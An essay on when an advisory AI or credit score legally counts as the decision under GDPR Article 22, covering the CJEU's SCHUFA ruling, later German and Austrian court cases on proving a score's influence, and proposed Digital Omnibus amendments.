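# When an Advisory AI Output Counts as the Real Decision

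## Advisory outputs, final decisions and why law separates them

An advisory output is a score, ranking, classification or recommendation that an AI system gives to whoever formally decides. Banks use these outputs to assess loan applications, employers to assess job candidates, immigration offices to assess visa applicants, and hospitals to identify patients who may soon get worse. The final decision-maker is the person or organisation whose act gives the decision its legal effect. When a bank refuses a loan, this means both the loan officer who signs the refusal and the bank the officer acts for.

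Most legal rules about decisions attach to the final act, the one with legal effect. An applicant can appeal against it, a regulator can ask for the reasons behind it, and somebody has to answer for it. This works well enough when the person who signs has weighed the case. When the person signs whatever the software suggests, the signature still has the legal effect, but the software's output has settled the matter. It is then an open question whether courts and regulators should treat that output as the decision. One candidate test comes from *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) looked at whether a credit score played a "determining role" in the outcome. Lawyers can also try applying the older tests for causation in negligence and other civil wrongs to a score.

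### From data to effect

A decision of this kind usually passes through five steps. An organisation collects personal data, such as income and repayment history. Software turns the data into a score. SCHUFA, the German credit agency in the CJEU case, places a consumer in a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes the consumer will behave as the group did. A score below a set cut-off then produces a recommendation to refuse. A person reads the recommendation and signs the decision. The decision takes effect, and the applicant does not get the loan.

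People throughout this process choose the data and set the cut-off, and a small change to the cut-off may alter more outcomes than months of careful reading by a loan officer. But those are choices about policy. Often, nobody looks at a particular applicant until someone signs the decision, which makes that step important.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications, and an AI score marks 200 of them "refuse". A loan officer signs every decision, refusing 190 of those 200 and none of the other 800. Each of the 190 people refused a loan has a letter with a human signature on it. The officer departed from the marks ten times, always in the applicant's favour.

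These figures could come from an officer who read every file and usually agreed with the software, or from one who glanced at the mark and signed, making exceptions only for ten applicants who telephoned to complain. The 190 cannot tell from their letters which officer they had.

### One organisation or two

In the two-party case, the lender runs its own tool, so the applicant deals with a single organisation that holds the data, produces the score and signs the letter. In the three-party case, a vendor produces the score and a client decides.

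OQ, the woman who brought the SCHUFA case, was in a three-party case. A lender turned her down after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries that she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of the method. It withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret, and added that its clients made the actual decisions. The clients, for their part, generally do not know how a score came about. The firm that could explain the refusal had therefore refused nobody, and the firm that had refused could not explain. (The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as a decision where the client draws strongly on it.)

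The effect of calling the score "the decision" depends on how many parties are involved. In the two-party case, the lender is generally responsible for both its software and its loan officer, so the label mainly changes which safeguards apply. In the three-party case, it can also mean that a second firm owes the applicant considerably more than it otherwise would. Some arrangements fall between the two, such as when a lender licenses a vendor's model and runs it on its own computers, so that the vendor wrote the software but did not score the applicant.

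### The text of Article 22

The best-known rule that distinguishes human from automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 22(1) gives a person "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". This includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The right applies only to decisions that have legal effects for the person or "similarly significantly" affect them.

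The CJEU breaks this down into three conditions, all of which must hold:

- there is a "decision";
- the decision rests solely on automated processing, which may include profiling;
- it has legal effects for the person, or affects the person in a similarly significant way.

The condition about effects is easy to apply in lending, since the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The terms "decision" and "solely" are harder to apply. In the lender's case, the officer's signature looks like the decision, and because an officer is involved, the decision does not look solely automated.

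Article 22 of the GDPR is worded as a right, but the CJEU reads it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. An organisation may make solely automated decisions with serious effects only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person keeps at least the right to obtain human intervention, to put their own view and to contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to the use of sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. The organisation must also tell people that it uses automated decision-making and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. If a decision falls outside Article 22, the prohibition and the special rights to a human reviewer and to contest the outcome do not apply. The ordinary rules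 of the GDPR still do, so a lender, for instance, needs a lawful ground for using the data, and the data must be accurate.

EU legislators may yet change the wording. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the amendments would make automated decisions about individuals easier. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until the European Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026). On 19 November a coalition that includes the French human rights league LDH was still urging legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights to the package (*Un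 an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

### How "a person decides" takes a system outside the rule

Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, tells the public in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that processing is automated where it happens "without human intervention". If the lender's software sent the refusals by itself, Article 22 would require the lender to have one of the three permitted grounds and to let applicants contest the result. On a quick reading of the guidance, the lender could argue that Article 22 does not apply if it pays an officer to sign the same letters.

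Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, notes that the European data protection authorities' guidelines ask for more than a signature. A person with the authority and competence to influence the decision must be meaningfully involved. But before this requirement can be enforced, someone has to find out that the person only signed, and the applicant is badly placed to do so.

The same defence appears outside data protection law. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office sorted visa applicants into three risk levels using a tool that took nationality into account, and officers scrutinised higher-risk applicants more closely. Two organisations challenged the tool as discriminatory and opaque. The Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Before any court heard the case, the Home Office promised to stop using the tool, so no judge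 ruled on the argument. The reply may well have described the workflow accurately, but Palmiotto reports that applicants of certain nationalities were more likely to be refused and waited longer for an answer, which makes it hard to believe that allocation had no effect on the outcome.

Lawmakers often require a person to be involved in algorithmic decisions. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define a "human in the loop" as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, and cite a count of more than forty US government policies that require human oversight or involvement. They also list regulatory arbitrage, arranging an activity so that a lighter rule covers it, among the ways law encourages organisations to keep a human in the loop. An organisation may therefore have a person sign off on a decision because a statute requires it, or because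 the organisation wants to avoid a statute. Neither reason gives much confidence that the person will disagree with the software when it is wrong.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output even when other available information contradicts it, is a psychological reason for doubt as well. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, uses a bank employee with a credit score as the standard example of a partly automated decision, and argues that many of the risks of discrimination are similar with or without the employee. People may follow a computer because its recommendations seem rational or infallible, or because they want to minimise their own responsibility. The second motive seems especially plausible in lending, because an officer who overrules a "refuse" mark will have to explain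 why if the borrower defaults, while one who follows it can point to the software. This is an argument about incentives, though, and researchers have to measure how often people actually follow such outputs.

### Between assisting and replacing a person

Distinguishing between a machine that decides and a person who decides is not enough in the field Palmiotto studied, because most systems there do not fall clearly on one side. She worked from researcher Derya Ozkul's survey of new technology in European migration and asylum procedures, and sorted the systems by what their output does in the process.

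Solely automated decisions were rare, and all of them favoured the applicant. Norway's immigration directorate, for example, grants some family residence permits and citizenship applications without a caseworker. If the software cannot approve an application, it goes to a person. The other systems fall into three groups.

*Automated triage* sorts cases and sends them down different paths. By March 2023, the UK had received more than 7.2 million applications from European residents who wanted to stay after Brexit. Software graded the applications by complexity and assigned them to caseworkers with suitable experience, who then decided each case.

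*Automated suspicion* flags a person for investigation. Since 2019 the Home Office has used a tool to detect sham marriages by rating couples who plan to marry as red or green. A high-risk rating could lead to interviews, home visits and a wedding delay of up to seventy days. Officials took each of these steps at their own discretion, at least formally.

*Automated evidence* helps to prove a fact that the decision depends on. Canada's refugee authority withdrew the status of two sisters, Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, after concluding that they were Kenyan, not Somali. The main evidence was a photo comparison made with facial recognition software. A court later found the withdrawal unreasonable and procedurally unfair.

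The groups overlap. For instance, the caseworker can also see the marriage tool's rating if the couple later apply for permanent residence, so a flag for investigators can become evidence in a different decision. Palmiotto concludes that none of the three groups counts as a solely automated decision under Article 22, because a person formally decides, but that all three can still harm people's fundamental rights. She prefers asking which rights a given use puts at risk to extending the concept of an automated decision to cover everything.

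Her evidence comes from one area of public administration, and she does not count how many systems belong in each group, so it is not a sound basis for estimating proportions among banks or employers. It does suggest that the simple contrast is too coarse, but it does not settle the lender's case. A "refuse" mark is evidence about credit risk if the officer weighs it against the rest of the file, but it works as an instruction if the officer signs without opening the file. The legal tests have to determine how much weight the person gave the output, which its role in the workflow does not reveal.

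### Two questions, and two senses of cause

People who ask whether an AI output was "the real decision" may be asking who must answer for a decision after it has caused harm (the responsibility question) or which uses of an AI system must have safeguards before any harm occurs (the oversight question).

Suppose one of the lender's 190 refusals rested on another person's debts, and the applicant lost a house because of it and wants compensation. A court examines one past file, and it can call the officer as a witness and ask for the computer logs. A regulator has to decide, before the lender switches the system on, whether it needs testing and trained reviewers, so there are no refusals to examine. The regulator has a description of the system, perhaps some trial figures, and a general idea of how loan officers behave. If the court gets responsibility wrong, the wrong party pays or the applicant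 gets nothing. A regulator who is too strict adds expense to a harmless system, and one who is too lax exposes all 1,000 applicants to harm. A test that serves a court well might therefore be nearly useless to the regulator.

Existing laws do not fully separate the questions. Article 22 contains both a prohibition that applies in advance and a right to contest a decision afterwards. The EU's AI Act treats AI systems much like products that must meet safety standards before sale, and it mostly addresses the oversight question. For example, it requires high-risk systems to be designed to help the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias. But as Palmiotto points out, the European Parliament also secured a right for individuals to an explanation of decisions taken with such systems.

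The responsibility question usually involves causation, and lawyers distinguish factual cause from legal cause. A factual cause is something that actually contributed to the result. Whether the score contributed to the refusal depends on what happened in the lender's office. Legal cause concerns whether the law should hold someone responsible for a particular consequence of that contribution. The office's electricity supplier contributed to the refusal in a sense, since the letter could not have gone out without power, but nobody would sue it. A vendor whose faulty score led to the refusal might owe compensation for the lost loan but not for the breakdown of the applicant's marriage a year later.

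The officer's signature can matter in both senses. If the officer studied the file and would have refused anyway, it is doubtful that the score was a factual cause. If the score swayed the officer, the vendor may still argue that the officer's choice intervened. In many legal systems, a later person's free and informed choice can relieve an earlier actor of responsibility, even if the earlier act contributed to the harm. An officer who never opened the file still made a choice, but it is hard to call that choice informed.

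## The EU Court's test of a determining role

The CJEU decided OQ's case, C-634/21, on 7 December 2023. Lawyers usually call it *SCHUFA*, after the credit agency. It was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, as Nathan Genicot notes in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). OQ had asked the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse to make SCHUFA hand over more information. The commissioner declined, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether a credit agency already makes a solely automated decision when it calculates a score, if the lender who receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

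The Court answered yes. The phrase "determining role" appears only once in its reasoning, in paragraph 50. The ruling itself, in paragraph 73, keeps the Wiesbaden court's words, "draws strongly".

Before the Court ruled, Advocate General Priit Pikamäe gave it independent, non-binding advice in an Opinion delivered on 16 March 2023. The judges cite the Opinion with approval on four points: Article 22 is a prohibition, SCHUFA's scoring is profiling, the concept of a decision is broad enough to include a score, and OQ would otherwise have nobody to ask for a proper explanation.

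### The steps of the argument

1. **"Decision" is a broad concept (paragraphs 44 to 46).** The GDPR does not define the word. Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects, and the preamble adds that a decision "may include a measure". The result of a creditworthiness calculation can therefore be a decision.
2. **The calculation is solely automated (paragraph 47).** Everyone in the case accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling.
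3. **The score significantly affects the applicant (paragraphs 48 and 49).** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases".
4. **Producing the score is then itself a decision (paragraph 50).** This holds where the score plays a determining role in the granting of credit.
5. **A narrower reading would leave a gap in protection (paragraphs 61 to 63).** If the score were only a preparatory act, the agency would escape Article 22, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

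### Moving the decision upstream

A bank stood between the score and the refusal, so the CJEU treated the score as the decision and applied the word "solely" to it instead of to the refusal. What the loan officer did would matter if the decision were the refusal, but software produced the score. The officer's conduct therefore becomes relevant only at the next step, as evidence of how strongly the bank relies on scores. Genicot finds the order of this analysis curious. The Court discusses the fact that the case concerns credit when it asks whether there is a decision, and whether the score determines the outcome for the consumer when it asks about legal effects, though one would expect the reverse.

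Defining a decision by its effects also means that the word excludes very little. Suppose an agency sends a lender an automatically retrieved record of an unpaid debt instead of a score, and the lender refuses nearly everyone who has such a record. The record affects the applicant as much as a low score does, so the Court's reasoning about effects would apply to it equally well. Yet it seems odd to call the record a decision, since it contains a fact and no prediction. The judges did not have to face this problem because the case before them involved a calculated score.

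Defining "decision" this broadly makes sense, though, because if only the final signature counted, a firm could control whether Article 22 applied by choosing where in its process to put that signature.

### "In almost all cases"

The CJEU's conclusion depends mostly on the step about effects, but the court took the underlying fact from the Wiesbaden court, because in this kind of procedure the national court finds the facts and the CJEU interprets EU law. The judgment repeats the Wiesbaden court's finding and its view that the score "normally determines" whether and how a lender will contract with the applicant. It gives no figures for banks, loans or refusals. Under the ruling, the score is therefore a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Somebody has to show that again for each lender, and German courts have since had to work out what evidence is enough.

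The Court set no threshold either. The loan officer in the earlier example refused 95% of the applicants marked "refuse" (190 of 200), which is presumably "almost all". If the officer had refused only 160, a fifth of the marked applicants would have received loans, and "almost all" would no longer fit, though "draws strongly" might. A lender could give the score half the weight, more than it gives to anything else, and still lend to many people with poor scores. "Draws strongly", the phrase in the ruling, is therefore looser than "almost all", the finding that supports it, and a lower court could reasonably follow either.

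The word "insufficient" is also a problem. SCHUFA told OQ that her score was 85.96%, but whether that is enough depends on the lender's cut-off, which SCHUFA does not set. If a bank calls every score below its cut-off insufficient, it will refuse almost everyone with an insufficient score more or less by definition, and the refusal rate shows only how seldom the bank makes exceptions to its own rule. One could therefore argue that the people who set the cut-off made the decision. The best reply is probably that they set a policy without considering OQ, whereas the score was about her. But the score led to a refusal because of that policy, and Genicot concedes that where a lender uses a cut-off, it is difficult to say exactly where the decision happens.

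### A low score can settle more than a high one

The finding in paragraph 48 concerns only low scores. Lenders often refuse applicants automatically below a threshold and consider other factors above it, so a low score can be enough for refusal even though a high score isn't enough for approval.

Suppose the loan officer in the example also refuses 240 of the 800 unmarked applicants for other reasons, such as unstable income. The officer still refuses 95% of the applicants marked "refuse" but grants loans to only 70% of the unmarked ones (560 out of 800). The software nearly determines the outcome for the applicants it marks and leaves it fairly open for the others.

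It is unclear whether the agency has made a decision about the people in the unmarked group. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, had already identified this problem. A court can judge significance by any effect a process might have, or only by the effects it did have on a particular person. If potential effects count, all 1,000 applicants are covered, since any of them might have received a mark. If only realised effects count, only the 190 who received both a mark and a refusal are covered. The other 240 people who were refused would have to complain about the officer.

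The wording of the ruling supports the reading that potential effects are enough. It covers the production of a score that a lender uses "to establish, implement or terminate" a contract, with no exception for good scores. This reading is also more practical, because a right to information is of little use if nobody can tell who has it until the lender refuses the loan.

### Near-sufficiency

The finding in paragraph 48 concerns what follows from a low score. An output is *nearly sufficient* for a result if, given the organisation's usual practice, the result almost always follows the output. In the lender's case, the relevant figure is the share of marked applications that end in refusal, P(refusal | mark) = 0.95. The CJEU does not use the term, but its conclusion rests on near-sufficiency.

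Under *SCHUFA*, a score can play a determining role if a low score almost always leads to refusal. The Court did not ask what would have happened without the score. Suppose a bank almost always refuses applicants with low scores and never lends to anyone without an income. If an applicant with a low score has just lost her job, the bank would refuse her even without the score, but the score can still play a determining role. Refusal rates would not show what would have happened without the score, since two lenders with identical rates can differ completely in what they would have done without it.

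One objection to this reading is that "draws strongly" seems to describe how a lender reasons, while a refusal rate describes only how its decisions turn out. The careful officer and the one who only glances at the score have the same 95% refusal rate. If only frequency mattered, the score would count as a decision in both offices, which seems wrong for the careful officer.

The objection is fair, and the test probably has two parts. The result must almost always follow the output, and it must do so because the final decision-maker relies on the output. The Wiesbaden court found that a low score *leads to* refusal, which implies both. But a decision-maker can rely on an output without it changing the result. An officer who refuses the unemployed applicant because of her mark, without opening her file, has relied on the mark completely, even though reading the file would have led to the same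 refusal.

It makes sense that the Court stopped there. OQ wanted information and corrections from SCHUFA rather than compensation for a lost loan. People can need information and corrections even if they never had a chance of getting the loan.

### A legal status that depends on the client

Under the ruling, SCHUFA may be making a decision about a consumer when it sends a score to a bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off, but not when it sends the same score to a bank that treats it as one factor among several. Genicot considers this hard to apply. The GDPR requires an organisation to tell people about automated decision-making at an early stage, so the agency would need to know in advance how its clients will use the score, and these may include landlords, employers and insurers as well as banks.

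An agency could respond by making clients promise in their contracts not to rely heavily on scores. That would help the agency's lawyers, but a loan officer with forty files to finish may never see the contract.

Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, whatever the client does with it, and cites a comparable approach in the United States. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers for a reasonable fee, along with the key factors that lowered them, regardless of how anyone later uses the scores. Genicot's approach would be much easier to administer, but in the EU, classifying a score as a decision also brings it under a prohibition, so agencies would have to justify even scores that hardly influence anybody.

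Once scoring counts as a decision, SCHUFA needs one of the three permitted grounds to avoid the prohibition. The only possible basis in national law was Paragraph 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this provision was compatible with the GDPR, because it regulates the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left that question to Wiesbaden, but warned in paragraph 71 that if the provision was incompatible, SCHUFA would be operating without a legal basis and in breach of Article 22.

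Even when a credit agency has a valid ground, the safeguards are awkward to apply to it. Paragraph 66 includes a right to human intervention by the organisation responsible for the automated decision. A person at SCHUFA can correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score, but cannot grant the loan.

### How far the gap argument reaches

The CJEU's last argument concerns the purpose of Article 22. In paragraph 61 the court saw a risk that firms would circumvent the article if three parties were involved and only the bank's act could count as a decision. In paragraph 63 it added that OQ could not get an explanation from either firm.

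This argument is persuasive on OQ's facts, but its second half would justify a wider rule than the one the Court adopted. If a bank gives the score modest weight and refuses someone in a close case, that applicant also cannot learn from the bank how the score was produced. This gap exists whenever one firm scores and another decides, whether or not the second firm draws strongly on the score. The Court limited its rule to strong reliance, in paragraph 62, because Article 22 applies only if the score significantly affects the person. The gap therefore helps to explain why a score can be a decision, but does little to show how much influence is enough.

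The gap argument is also much weaker when a lender runs its own tool, because the applicant can direct every question to the lender. The worry about circumvention still applies.

### What the agency must explain

The Court ruled on credit scoring again on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *SCHUFA* had made it possible to claim "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a score, and the new case concerned what that information must contain.

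The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough, because an ordinary person could not follow either. The Court suggested that an agency might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the competing interests in the particular case. A refusal like the one SCHUFA gave OQ would therefore no longer be final.

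The suggested explanation covers what would have happened otherwise, which *SCHUFA* left out of the test for a decision, but only for the step from the data to the score. An agency can tell an applicant that two fewer missed payments would have raised her score by ten points, but not that the bank would then have lent her the money, unless it knows the bank's cut-off and what else the bank considered.

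### Processes with several stages, and AI tools beyond credit

Credit scoring is fairly simple, with one score and one lender. Binns and Veale wrote about profiling with multiple stages, some manual and some automated, and doubted that courts or regulators could find clear, fair and consistent interpretations of Article 22 for many realistic cases. Two of the complications they raised were that it can be unclear where the decision is made, and that focusing on the final step may distract from earlier ones. *SCHUFA* partly addresses both by allowing an earlier step to count as the decision.

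Automation early in a process can rule out outcomes even if people contribute properly later. Suppose an employer's software reduces 1,000 job applications to a shortlist of fifty, and a panel carefully interviews all fifty and hires five. The panel's care makes no difference to the 950 people the software left out. A test of near-sufficiency handles this case well, since a low ranking always leads to rejection. The example also shows the same imbalance as credit scoring, because a shortlisted applicant has only a one in ten chance of a job.

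*SCHUFA* is less helpful for what Binns and Veale call selective automation, where human input is adequate in general but missing for some groups. Say that 100 of the lender's 200 marked applicants apply online, and the officer refuses them all without reading their applications. The other 100 come to a branch, where the officer talks to them and refuses 60. The overall refusal rate is 80%, which might not count as "almost all", even though the refusals of online applicants were fully automatic. A court would have to decide which group to count before it could apply the test, and the EU Court gave no guidance on that in its judgment.

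On the day of the judgment, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information argued in *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023) that the court's reasoning carries over to many AI systems. The examples were software that pre-sorts job applications and software that picks out suitable patients for a medical study. Their results are "only pure suggestions at first glance", but the Commissioner argued that they can be decisions in their own right if they play a decisive role. For the process to stay outside Article 22, the person who decides needs the expertise and time to scrutinise the suggestion, and must be able to override it.

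Extending the ruling to pre-sorting is convincing, for the reason given in the shortlist example. The study is a harder case because a patient whom the software passes over may lose access to a promising treatment or merely to a questionnaire, and only the first looks like a significant effect. The Hamburg Commissioner also relies on the fact that AI systems develop criteria that people can barely understand. The CJEU mentioned that lenders generally lack information about how a score arises, but it did not make opacity a condition, so a transparent scoring rule with five inputs could play a determining role just as easily. The extension is a regulator's interpretation and goes beyond the text of the ruling, which concerns credit agencies that pass scores to third parties.

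### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The Digital Omnibus could change the legal consequences of calling a score a decision. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft, sets out the European Commission's proposed wording alongside the Council's changes. The Commission proposed replacing Article 22's phrase about a "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a statement that a decision with serious effects may rest solely on automated processing only if one of the three existing grounds applies. The CJEU already reads the article as a prohibition with exceptions, but the new wording may still matter in practice because a provision that begins with what organisations may do gives an applicant less to invoke.

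The more concrete change concerns contracts. A firm can currently automate a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, but someone can object that a human could have decided instead. Under the Commission's text that objection would fail, so a lender could automate its refusals even if its officers were able to handle them.

This wording does not change the meaning of "decision", so the test from *SCHUFA* would still apply. The change would make it easier to justify automation once the test is met. It might help credit agencies as well as lenders. SCHUFA has no contract with the consumers it scores, but the exception refers to a contract with "a data controller", and an agency could argue that this includes the loan agreement with the bank.

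The Council's position on this has changed between drafts. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, welcomed the first compromise text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to be gone. A second compromise in April brought back changes to Article 22 in a milder form. According to the explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the new text preserved the prohibition, its limited exemptions and its character as a right. The easier reading of contractual necessity reappeared in recital 38, part of the preamble. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) describes a similar shift across the package in June, when much of what remained of the reforms moved into recitals and regulators' guidance. Recitals can influence how judges read a law, but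 they are not binding in the way its articles are.

*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position the member states adopted in October. The accounts by Rudl and White concentrate on cookies, AI training and the definition of personal data. In late November, Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for consumer protection and justice, was still defending the package. *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball) quotes him telling a conference that simplification "does not mean deregulation". Parliament does not expect to have its own position until February 2027, so in December 2026 Article 22 still has its original wording, and national courts must still apply it as the CJEU read it in *SCHUFA*.

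## Proving in court that a score decided

*SCHUFA* left national courts to establish, for each lender, whether a score was decisive. An applicant will find it hard to prove that it was, because the evidence is split between the bank and the agency, just as the explanation was in OQ's case. The applicant has only a refusal letter, often without reasons.

German courts disagreed for almost three years about how much a claimant had to prove. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* surveys the cases. The regional court in Leipzig required only an abstract risk that a score would be decisive. The regional court in Bamberg inferred decisive influence from banks' letters and from the fact that firms pay for scores. The higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich required specific proof that the score had determined the particular refusal, and they rejected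 claims without it. Most claimants could not provide this proof because it was in the banks' files.

### The judgments of 21 October 2026

The Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, considered this problem in case I ZR 227/25 and three parallel cases. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the claimant in the first case received a letter from SCHUFA in October 2023. The letter listed every score the agency had sent to its clients in the previous twelve months, along with a "base score" of 20.22%. For enquiries by a single bank, the estimated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain the difference.

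He sued to find out how SCHUFA had calculated the figures. The regional court in Chemnitz dismissed this part of his claim, but the higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, the weights of the criteria that influenced his score most. SCHUFA appealed.

The BGH agreed with the Dresden court that calculating a score is a decision and that SCHUFA's process is automated. But the Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the score had actually harmed the claimant. The BGH held that a score significantly affects a person only if a third party relies on it decisively when entering, performing or ending a contract. Binns and Veale had distinguished the effects a process might have from the effects it did have, and the CJEU's wording seemed to favour counting potential effects. The BGH required actual effects for the right to an explanation.

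That alone would have left applicants with the same problem of proof, so the court made the proof easier. An applicant must show that the agency sent a score to a firm, and that the firm or an affiliated company made an adverse decision about a contract at around the same time. A court will then presume that the decision was largely due to the score unless the agency rebuts this.

The BGH based the presumption on the EU principle of effectiveness, under which national procedure must not make rights under EU law practically impossible to enforce. Three parties are involved and none of them holds all the information, so without the presumption the right to an explanation could become worthless. The judges expressly departed from stricter rulings by six appeal courts, in Brandenburg, Hamm, Munich, Nuremberg, Stuttgart and Berlin (the Kammergericht).

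One argument against any such presumption was that German law requires banks to assess creditworthiness themselves, so they cannot look only at a score. The BGH replied that this duty does not show how much weight the score has in practice. This seems right, because an officer can breach the duty by signing refusals without opening the files.

The right may not cover the base score. SCHUFA said it calculates this score only to inform the person concerned and never sends it to anyone else. If that is true, no bank can have relied on the score, and the BGH would not require SCHUFA to explain it.

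SCHUFA formally won all four appeals. The BGH set aside the orders against it and sent the cases back to the court in Dresden, which must now check each score separately (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). The claimants have to rewrite two of their requests because the judges found it too vague to ask which criteria influence a score "most strongly" or what its "significance" is.

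If the claimants succeed, they should get much more information than the 2023 letter gave them. Pfitzer explains that a table rating each type of data from "++" to "–" will not be enough. SCHUFA would have to explain how it arrived at the ratings, how it weighs the types of data against each other, and obvious puzzles such as widely differing scores. It could not avoid this by making a general appeal to trade secrecy.

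### How much timing can prove

If a lender requests a score for every application, a refusal that follows a score is weak evidence that the score influenced the decision. Suppose an outside agency supplies the marks in the earlier example. The lender refuses 190 of the 200 marked applicants. It also refuses 240 of the 800 unmarked ones, for reasons such as unstable income. All 430 can show that they were refused soon after being scored, but the software had not recommended refusal for 240 of them, more than half.

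The presumption is therefore hard to defend as a description of how refusals usually come about, but easier to defend as a rule about who should bear the risk when evidence is missing. The agency chose its clients and has contracts with them, so it can ask them what they did with the score. The applicant can ask too, but the bank has little reason to answer.

LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court's judgment of 29 April 2025, used a somewhat different presumption. The claimant had tried to borrow about €2,500 or €3,000 from several banks, all of which had refused. The court made her show the refusals first. The judge went through SCHUFA's list of enquiries with her, and she ruled some out herself, including one for a newspaper subscription that was still running.

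Once the refusals were clear, the court presumed that the score had guided the banks because they paid to use SCHUFA's services. It added that the applicant did not have to prove that the bank had refused without any further check, at least where the score was bad. The court said a second, individual review after a bad SCHUFA report would be "highly unusual" in largely automated mass business. The judge thought that for bigger loans, even a good report would probably be one criterion among several.

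Payment is a poor basis for the presumption, because firms also pay for information they use as a minor check. The condition about a bad score is more useful. In the example, it would exclude the 240 unmarked applicants and leave the 190 whose refusals match the software's recommendation. The BGH's presumption, as Pfitzer reports it, has no such condition, though an agency could presumably rebut it by pointing to a good score.

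The Bayreuth judgment also shows that the presumption does little to prove loss. SCHUFA had to pay the claimant €3,000 for the sense of powerlessness caused by an opaque automated process. She got nothing for the loans she was refused, because the banks might well have refused her even if SCHUFA had followed the rules.

### The Austrian demand for a concrete decision

Austria's highest administrative court seems at first to have rejected this approach. In April 2019 a mail-order company looked up a customer's score with a credit agency. A bad score could lead the company's system to refuse purchase on account or by instalments. A lower court ruled that the agency owed the customer an explanation, because the agency's clients paid for the score and it was a decisive factor in how they dealt with customers.

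On 11 June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) set that ruling aside. It held that the possibility that a score had influenced something was not enough, and that general statements about paid scores could not replace a finding about a specific decision. The lower court had not established that the company had refused this customer anything.

The conflict with Germany is smaller than it looks. The Bayreuth court also required actual refusals, and used payment only to connect them with the score. The BGH requires an adverse decision as well. All three courts would probably have ruled against the mail-order customer on these findings. It is still open whether Austrian judges would accept timing as proof of influence once a customer has shown a refusal.

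### What could rebut the presumption

In German procedure, a party can usually defeat a factual presumption by proving circumstances that make another explanation a serious possibility, without having to prove the opposite. If the agency does this, the applicant must again prove the score's influence without the bank's files, so the value of the BGH's ruling depends on how readily judges accept a rebuttal.

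SCHUFA's arguments had little success at LG Bayreuth. It said that its contracts barred clients from processing the score further by automated means, but the court noted that it offered no evidence of how the banks had actually decided. It also disputed the refusals by pleading that it knew nothing about them. The judge doubted that it could plead this, since it had contracts with the banks and could have asked them.

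The most persuasive evidence would come from the applicant's own file. Income probably mattered if the bank's log shows that an officer requested payslips after seeing the score and refused the loan once they arrived, but probably didn't if the officer refused thirty seconds after the score came in. Figures on how often the bank lends to people with similar scores could also help, although the ten exceptions the loan officer made for applicants who telephoned would be weak evidence about someone who never called.

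PayTechLaw advises lenders who want to keep the score from being decisive to record its weight alongside other criteria, and to document any human involvement. A bank that treats a low score as an automatic ground for refusal risks coming under Article 22 itself, so it has a reason to play down the score's role. A court should therefore be somewhat wary of what a bank says later and give more weight to records made at the time.

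An Austrian case shows what sort of records can persuade a court. Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) developed a system, AMAS, that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work from data such as age, gender, education and health, and sorted them into three groups. People in the lowest group were not eligible for expensive specialised training. The data protection authority banned the system from January 2021.

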